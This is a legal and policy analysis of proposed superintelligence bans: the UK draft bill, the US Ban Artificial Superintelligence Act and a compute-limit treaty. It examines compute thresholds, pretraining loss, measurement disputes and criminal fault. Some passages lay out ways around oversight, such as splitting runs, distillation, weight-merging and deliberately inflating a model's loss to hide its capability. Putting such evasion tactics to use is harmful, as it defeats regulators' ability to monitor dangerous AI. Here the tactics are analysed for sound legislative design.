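The draft treats compute differently from automated research. Nobody would commit a crime just by buying too many chips or training too large a model. The minister could designate companies that supply computing capacity, giving priority to the largest. Each designated company would have to record who its customers are, how much capacity they receive and, as far as it knows, what they want it for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its machines for an offense under the Act. These duties resemble the reporting rules for explosives precursors, but the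 draft has no equivalent of the concentration limits on those chemicals. Breaching the duties without a reasonable excuse would lead to a civil penalty, but giving false information to conceal what is going on would be a crime.

Ministers could still stop a particular training run. They could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that a developer had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing might contribute to superintelligence. They could also give an emergency direction, even to a developer that had done nothing wrong, if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill. The direction would last up to six months and could be renewed. Disobeying either order would be a crime, so ministers could limit the compute of an individual developer, but no limit would apply to all developers in advance.

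The draft has no possession offense either. Someone who kept the weights of a superintelligence on a disk and never ran them would not be guilty of deploying or operating it. Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws to charge someone who stole the weights but had not yet used them.

#### Where the offenses apply and what happens to those who stop

Under clause 38, a person commits an offense only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. The work can be technical or organizational, so a London team that designed a model and trained it in an American data center might be covered, but a company that did everything in California would not be.

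The draft is more lenient than terrorism law toward developers that stop. Clause 23 requires the minister to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from disclosing accidents. Only those who had taken prescribed measures to avoid breaking the law would benefit. But the offenses would come into force three months after the bill became law, while the minister would have six months to set up the scheme. A developer that discovered something alarming in between might have to decide whether to report it without knowing what protection it would get.

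### Mistakes in the draft

Several cross-references in ControlAI's draft are wrong. Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offense under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections. The meaning is obvious, and a court would probably apply the life sentence anyway. Clause 20 is more awkward because it sets a fine for breaching section 13(7), which is the minister's own duty to review the case for the precautions. The offense is in 13(9). Read literally, the draft would make it a crime to break the precautions but set no penalty. English courts can correct a plain drafting mistake, but they are cautious about it when that would mean punishing someone.

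An error in clause 6 could have a larger effect. When the minister adds an accelerant to the list, pursuing it becomes a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. The draft seems intended to require both Houses of Parliament to approve each addition, as it does for new precursor skills. But clause 6(5) applies this requirement to regulations made "under subsection (5)", which is itself, when it should refer to subsection (4). The default procedure in clause 39 would arguably apply instead, so the new crime would take effect unless either House voted against it.

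Clauses 6(3), 25(2) and 34(3) contain smaller slips of the same kind. Parliament could correct them all quickly if the bill ever reached detailed scrutiny.

### The reception in Britain

Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence built in Britain would be like a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. According to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026), the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

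The government had already refused to back a ban. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the government's position that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Without government support, the bill depended on the few Fridays that the Commons sets aside for private members' bills. The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday, November 13. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind others on these days, and if time runs out, a single MP can stop a bill from advancing by objecting.

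Five days after that date, a committee of MPs published a different set of proposals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law on AI safety. Officials have no statutory power to gain access to models, for example, and depend on voluntary cooperation. Nor can they halt a deployment, and there are too few controls on how companies train AI systems and use them internally before release. The committee suggested that five approaches might be necessary together:

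- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights with remedies for people whose rights are infringed;
- criminal offenses of misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

Misuse offenses would mainly affect people who use a model to do harm. They would fit fairly easily into existing criminal law, because a person who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers has committed a wrong against an obvious victim. They would not cover a developer that meant no harm but lost control of its own system. The duty to prevent harm comes closer to covering that case, and it resembles the precautions in clause 13 more than the life sentences in clause 7. The committee accepted that none of the five would be enough alone. It also noted that most leading developers are based in the United States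 and China, beyond the reach of British law, and asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department to regulate AI.

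*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from before they introduced the bill, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covered systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. The first definition seems to have become narrower by the time they unveiled the bill. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), a system would have to exceed human ability, so one that only matched a competent human professional would no longer meet that definition.

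The second definition closely resembles clause 3 of the British draft, since both depend on whether a system could defeat human authorities. The first has no British equivalent. It could apply to a system that was better than people at most intellectual work but posed no threat to the government.

#### A ban on precursor traits

The bill's list of precursor traits is the part most likely to affect companies now. Del Schlangen's critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes the bill as introduced. A precursor trait is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and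 purely internal use counts as deployment. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The American offense is mostly one of having or making a thing the legislature has banned for what it is, like section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. It covers more people than the British bill. A British company could own a model capable of automating AI research if it had not tried to produce that ability and did not use it, but an American company would break the law by keeping the same model. A hobbyist might also break the law by keeping a downloaded open-weight model and recklessly ignoring signs that it could hack into computers. An investor could be liable for funding the developer.

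Reason objects that the bill would punish developers for what systems could do rather than for harm they have done. The same objection applies to every preparatory and possession offense, including a ban on keeping grenades, so it does not identify a flaw particular to this bill. Schlangen has a better argument about the definitions. Sanders and Casar said when they announced the bill that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would make it illegal to possess the leading commercial models on the day it took effect.

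The research trait is open to dispute. The nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A jury could decide either way on whether this "greatly" accelerated research. But Schlangen points out that a system that can automate research has the trait regardless of how much it accelerates it.

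Supporters of the bill might welcome this result, because they want to stop frontier development. But a law that made already downloaded copies of capable open-weight models contraband would need a transition period or an exemption for ordinary users.

#### The pause and the penalties

The pause would apply to the most advanced AI systems until the new department had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy them. It is the closest thing in the American bill to a training offense, because it would stop companies from developing an advanced system for any purpose. The sponsors' summary gives no numerical limit above which development counts as advanced. If the final law set one, breaking the pause would be a threshold offense. Otherwise a court would have to decide how advanced the work was.

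Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison suits a company that knowingly builds a system able to overthrow the government, but it is harder to defend for someone who recklessly keeps a model that is good at hacking.

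The sponsors' summary attaches these penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress has to provide for it in each statute. Attempt also requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a company that denied wanting superintelligence. It would be much easier to prove that a company intended to automate AI research, since some companies have announced that goal. The precursor list would therefore make the attempt provision more useful as well as creating new completed crimes. The word "circumvent" could cover a company that split up its work to avoid the pause, as Waldemar Ratzlaf split up his cash.

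#### The reception in the United States

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, according to Cappelletti. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either wonderfully or terribly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

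Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight even from the heads of leading AI companies. Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he said it should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A narrower bill would have to define it, and would then largely overlap with clause 14 of the British draft.

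### A treaty with numbers

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training compute directly, an approach both bills avoid. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

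Their agreement would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by recent standards. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that much compute. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would let the coalition change it.

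The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit on training, but only about a week to reach the lower one. The chip restriction would therefore do much more to prevent secret runs above the upper limit than unapproved runs above the lower one.

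A treaty binds states, so each member would need its own laws to enforce these limits against companies. The limits would easily fit familiar types of offense. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be a pure threshold offense, like driving over the alcohol limit, and no license could permit it. Training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without approval would resemble possessing a strong explosives precursor without a license. Keeping more than a set number of chips outside a monitored facility would be a possession offense.

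Scher and colleagues also ask states to use "legal prohibitions" against research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They include this because better algorithms could make models more capable without more compute. A state that made such research a crime would have to describe it in words, as clause 14 does, and prosecutors could not count operations to determine whether a researcher had broken the law.

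## Choosing and measuring the training limit

The legislature first has to decide what to restrict. It could limit training compute or a model's measured abilities, or ban a method, such as letting AI systems carry out AI research. The limit should track the danger reasonably well. Because this is a criminal law, developers must also be able to tell in advance whether they would cross the limit, and a court must be able to check afterwards whether they did.

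### Banning the outcome

A simpler law that banned only the building of superintelligence would invite evasion, according to an objection from corporate legal practice, because it would define the offense by its outcome. Companies' lawyers would look for ways around the definition. If superintelligence meant a system that exceeded people at a broad range of tasks, they might advise a company to keep its model poor at a few of them, sell it as several specialist products, or avoid tests that would show how capable it was. Each new version would be arguably legal until one clearly broke the ban, and the company would already have built superintelligence by then.

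Companies would look for ways around a numerical limit too, and a legislature would need rules against splitting up a training run, like the rules against splitting up bank deposits. But the dispute would at least concern an early step. Similarly, international nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because a country needs one or the other to make a bomb and both are hard to get. A compute limit works the same way only if superintelligence needs a very large training run. If a small team could build it on cheap hardware, the limit would not stop them.

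### Estimating training compute

For the usual kind of language model, developers can estimate the compute of a planned run with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, nearly all of them weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

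Suppose a company plans to train a model with 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters on 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the legal limit is 10<sup>26</sup>, the run is 4% below it and therefore lawful.

This first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text, is called pretraining. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. That takes another 10<sup>25</sup> operations and brings the total to 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>, 6% over the limit. If the company has 10,000 chips that each average 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, pretraining takes 111 days, and the company crosses the limit on the fifth day of reinforcement learning, although the model is probably no more dangerous at the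 end of that day than at the start.

Investigators could check the total for a court either by putting the model's size and the amount of data into the formula or by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, says one of the main attractions of compute as a legal measure is that developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards.

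The two calculations will rarely agree exactly. The formula leaves out some operations, and computers repeat work when equipment fails. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a prosecutor who put all of them into the formula might overstate the compute tenfold. In the example, an error of a few percent would decide whether the company had committed a crime. The statute should therefore specify how to count operations and give the accused the benefit of any doubt, much as police must use the lower of two breath readings from a driver.

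### What counts toward the total

Even with perfect records, the company's guilt depends on which computation the law counts toward the limit. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard, and most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. If the law counted only that run, the company would be innocent however much reinforcement learning it did. The European Union's AI Act counts a broader total that includes pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on more specialized data) and the generation of synthetic data. California's SB 53 expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

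The choice can make a much larger difference than 10%, as these invented cases show. The figures are in units of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so anything above 1 is over the limit.

| What the developer does | New pretraining only | A broader count |
|---|---|---|
| Adds reinforcement learning to the run described above | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Has an existing model of the same size write a quarter of the training text | 0.96 | 1.04, including the writing |
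| Averages the weights of two models, each made by adding 0.4 to a shared base model that took 0.4 | 0.4 for each | 1.2, including the base once |
| Trains a small model on the outputs of a large one that took 2 | 0.03 | 2.03, including the large model |

Counting later training toward the limit is the easiest of these decisions, because otherwise a developer could stop pretraining just below the limit and continue training under another name. But this rule could also put a small firm over the limit for slightly adjusting another developer's model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned model as a separate one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In a criminal ban, an allowance that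 size would protect small firms but would also let a large one exceed the limit by 30%.

One engineer could merge two models in minutes by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. The merged model's combined training could exceed the limit even though the engineer never started a training run. A law that defined the crime as *training* above the limit might not cover this. It would have to cover making a model whose combined training exceeded the limit.

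Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. It is hard to distinguish from using synthetic data, since in both cases one model learns from text that another has written. If the law counts only the operations spent writing the text, distillation is an easy way to get around the limit. If it also counts the operations spent training the model that wrote the text, anyone who trains on a chatbot's answers may have to count all the operations used to train the chatbot. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 compromised by covering models distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

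Even the broadest count of training compute would miss some improvements. A developer can make a finished model more capable without more training by letting it work on each problem for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing laws that use training compute and found that none imposes a duty based on this later computation, called inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) suggests that this gap may matter less than it seems, because a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference may need a large data center that the authorities are already monitoring.

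### Measured abilities

A limit on what a model can do would be closer to the danger, but a developer often cannot know in advance whether its model will cross that limit. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could hardly do arithmetic. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes performance jumping at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual improvement. Even if they are right, this would help a developer little, because a criminal limit would also depend on whether a model reached a fixed score.

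A court would have the advantage of examining the finished model. Its experts could test the model, but the results would depend on how they ran it, and each side could commission its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

#### Pretraining loss

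OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and ability. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. If the probability is one, the loss is zero. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested that companies commit to staying within agreed limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

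A legislature could make it a crime to train a model with a loss below a certain figure. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, so a developer can usually forecast it from smaller runs. Better pretraining methods also lower loss, so the limit would not weaken as they were developed.

But loss does not reflect what happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A company could obey a limit on loss and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead.

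A company could also raise its model's loss to make the model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with a company that had a plausible technical reason to train its model for a slightly different task. Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit as one part of a voluntary standard, because companies and auditors could amend it as they discovered tricks. A criminal court has to apply the definition in force at the time, and it might have to decide whether the company had raised the loss on purpose, even though a numerical limit was supposed to avoid arguments about intent.

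Different companies' models divide text into tokens in different ways and learn from different data. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this makes the models' scores hard to compare or regulate. The legislature would need an official test and a way to convert the results.

### Methods

A ban on a method, such as automated AI research, would apply before the dangerous model existed. The developer ought to know how it does its own research, so in principle it would have fair warning. The uncertainty is about how much use of AI counts as automated research. Asking an AI system to fix a line of code does not count and leaving thousands of AI agents to design the next model does, but most companies will be somewhere between.

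A court would find it hard to determine how far AI was speeding up a company's research. METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied this question there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine them. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A court could order a company to hand over such evidence, but it would then face the same uncertainty, which would favor the accused.

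The legislature could choose a narrower rule that is easier to check, such as forbidding an AI system to start a large training run unless a named employee has approved the design. The company's computer logs would show whether the employee had approved the design, but not whether the employee had thought about it. The British draft's offense of automated research has the same weakness. In general, the more precisely a law describes a method, the easier it is for a developer to use a slightly different one.

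### How precise a criminal law must be

Legislators might respond by using broad words and leaving the courts to apply them. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, requires criminal law to be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids, but the standard is not very strict for businesses. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell, including vitamin C and hydrogen peroxide, argued that the definition of a medicinal product was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint, partly because people who run a business can take legal advice about the risks. That reasoning could apply even more strongly to an AI company with a large legal department.

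American courts can strike down a criminal statute for vagueness, as the Supreme Court did in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) with part of a sentencing law covering crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The law required judges to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court did not object to laws that apply a substantial-risk standard to a defendant's real conduct.

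The American bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is somewhere in between. The accused's model would already exist, but the jury would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, with no agreed theory of how it would occur. A compute limit avoids this problem if the statute also defines which compute counts.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A compute limit is clear, but it becomes less effective over time as developers learn to get more from each operation. If their methods improve threefold every year, a run of C operations after *t* years achieves what C × 3<sup>t</sup> operations would have achieved at the start. After two years, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations achieves what 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> did when the law came into force. To keep the protection that a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> originally gave, the legislature would by then have to cut it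 to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Threefold is a common estimate. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year, thanks to better training techniques and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets out three estimates that all fall between roughly three and four. Others differ widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, from a study published in 2024.
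- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable.
- *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes sixtyfold. It concerns the cost of matching an ability that somebody has already achieved, which is what matters if the aim is to keep a known dangerous ability out of reach.

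Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data collections from each year. They trained small models on these combinations, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, or 1.9 times per year. If data matters this much at larger scales too, a law against research into better algorithms would not address much of the problem. Patel and Han caution that data may matter less for large models.

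The table applies some of these estimates to a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What a 10<sup>26</sup> run matches after two years | Limit that would give the original protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Epoch AI | 3 | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, upper end | 6 | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
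| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| The LessWrong post | 60 | 3.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

There may be no single correct multiplier, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, but finds that the gain might be only twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year, for runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and fourfold at 10<sup>25</sup>. A government therefore could not rely on small experiments to measure how fast its limit was weakening. It would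 need data from runs close to the limit, most of which belong to the companies it was regulating.

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, and Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when training becomes more efficient, so the yearly efficiency gain cannot be calculated from the loss curve alone, and the faster decline does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast.

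A less dramatic explanation, from the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity it already had. This is plausible, but it would mean that a developer can accumulate improvements and apply them all at once, so a government that had based its limit on the slow years would have set it too high. If efficiency gains have instead accelerated, the figure of threefold a year may already be out of date.

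Lowering the limit cannot solve the problem forever. Barnett notes that better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on small groups of unmonitored chips, and that a compute limit would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough. He thinks a government would probably have to restrict some research as well to restrain AI for more than a few months. A compute limit could delay the need to define forbidden research, but perhaps not for long.

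### Limits that trigger duties

Several governments already use training compute in law, but none of the main examples makes it a crime to exceed a limit. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose that risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to identify frontier models, whose developers must meet transparency requirements and report incidents. Companies that breach these duties face fines or civil penalties, but they can still train larger models.

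*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a practical compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. This compromise is easy to accept when crossing the threshold only brings more scrutiny. If a harmless model exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations, its developer has to write unnecessary reports. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the regulator can look for it in other ways. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using compute as a filter that leads to closer examination, but under a criminal ban, a developer who crossed the threshold might be convicted without that examination.

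Some critics think compute is too crude even as a filter. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Her objection is stronger against a prison sentence than against a reporting duty. But the alternatives have worse problems in court, and a crude limit that developers understand may be fairer than a subtle one that confuses them.

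The two kinds of limit also need to move in opposite directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the 10<sup>26</sup> trigger is supposed to rise over time, so that it still affects only a few of the most advanced systems. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed trigger would soon cover ordinary products. A ban is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, so its limit has to fall as methods improve, even though it would then affect more and more companies. A legislature that copied 10<sup>26</sup> from California and kept raising it would weaken its ban with each revision.

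ControlAI's earlier plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposed something between a trigger and a ban. Developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and would have to submit plans for managing the risks, including how to shut a system down. The regulator could also prohibit dangerous abilities in models below that limit. Under a licensing system, the crime would be training without permission, and the exact limit would matter less because an official could consider each model before training.

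### Letting ministers revise the limit

If the right limit might fall tenfold or more in two years, Parliament could hardly pass a new Act for each change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the European Commission's power to update the AI Act's threshold without new legislation. It also suggests testing models' abilities to help set the compute limit. Such tests would be too uncertain to decide a trial, but this use of them is sensible because experts could argue about the results when advising the minister, and a defendant would be judged only against the resulting number.

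The objection to setting the limit by regulation is that a minister would decide what counts as a serious crime. Members of Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but not amend them, and the House of Commons almost never rejects them. A minister who lowered the limit from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations could, after a short debate, make an ordinary commercial project an offense with a long prison sentence. Companies that had already trained their largest models might benefit from the change, and they would probably be among those advising the government.

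Britain already uses this arrangement for drugs. Supplying a Class A drug carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and ministers can add substances to the list of controlled drugs by an order that both Houses approve. They must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs but need not follow its advice. In 2023 the government banned nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, as a Class C drug although the council had recommended against it. Consulting AI experts would likewise give a minister better information, but it would not prevent a political decision.

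The United States has a similar precedent in *Touby v. United States* (1991), where the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General make it a crime to manufacture a new drug by temporarily banning it. Congress had limited this power by requiring the Attorney General to find that the ban was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, and by making the ban expire unless the government went through the full procedure.

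German law is stricter. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down an offense in a beef labeling law, punishable by up to one year in prison, because it let a ministry decide by regulation which breaches of European rules were criminal. The legislature has to make that decision itself. A German statute that banned training above a limit but let a ministry choose the number would be at serious risk of being struck down, although one that fixed a number and allowed small technical adjustments might survive.

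Parliament could limit the minister's power in several ways. It could write a schedule into the Act, for example by dividing the limit by three every January, so that developers would know years ahead what would be illegal. But the schedule would be wrong if progress departed from it, as OpenAI's losses departed from their earlier trend. Parliament could also allow emergency orders that lapse after a few weeks unless both Houses approve them, as temporary drug bans do. Or it could set a minimum and a maximum and let the minister choose a limit between them. On the estimates above, though, the limit that would preserve the original protection after two years could be anywhere from 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and bounds that wide would hardly restrict the minister.

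## What the accused must know and who must prove it

Once a legislature has set a limit, it must decide what people have to know or intend before they are guilty of exceeding it. Suppose it makes it a crime to take part in training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without a license. Three unlicensed companies each train a model with 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and prosecutors charge one person from each:

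- An executive ordered the first run, knowing how large it would be and that the company had no license. She wanted a better commercial product.
- An engineer planned the second run. He forgot to count the reinforcement learning and believed that the total was 0.96 × 10<sup>26</sup>.
- A researcher worked on the third run and knew its size, but her manager had told her that the company had a license.

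### Four possible fault elements

| Fault element | Executive | Engineer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to create superintelligence | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge that the run exceeds the limit | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, unless she must also know that there is no license |
| Recklessness about exceeding the limit | Guilty | Guilty only if he realized that his total might be wrong | Guilty, unless she must also be reckless about the license |
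| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

If the prosecution had to prove intent to create superintelligence, as it must prove terrorist intent under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, all three would be acquitted, and a numerical limit would achieve very little.

A knowledge requirement would convict the executive and acquit the engineer, which seems fair, but it would also reward companies for not counting carefully. A recklessness standard would cover an executive who suspected the total was too high and told her staff not to work it out, but it would still acquit an engineer who never doubted his arithmetic. Strict liability would convict even an engineer who had checked his figures twice against faulty records.

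A legislature could instead require recklessness about creating superintelligence. A jury would then have to estimate how likely the defendant's work was to create it, and the limit on precursor AI is supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

### What English courts presume

If Parliament left out the fault element, the courts would usually supply one. The leading modern example is *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The accused, who was 15, was charged with inciting a child under 14 to commit an indecent act. He said he had honestly believed that the girl was over 14. The statute did not specify what he had to know about her age.

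The Lords held that courts must presume a fault element unless Parliament has excluded it expressly or by a "compellingly clear" implication. They also held that an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one, is enough for an acquittal. On that approach the engineer would be innocent however careless he had been, although a jury might not believe that anyone had made such an obvious mistake.

The presumption is strong, but prosecutors sometimes overcome it. In *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), three men carried the flag of the PKK, a banned Kurdish organization, at a demonstration in London. The UK Supreme Court held that to be guilty they had to know they were carrying a flag, but not what it stood for. The maximum sentence for the offense is only six months, and none of the three went to prison.

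Strict liability does not require a light penalty, however. English courts have long treated possession of a prohibited firearm as a strict liability offense, despite its ten-year maximum sentence. In *Williams v R* (2012), the Court of Appeal quoted an earlier case's reasoning that it would be too easy for an accused to lie convincingly about not recognizing what he was carrying.

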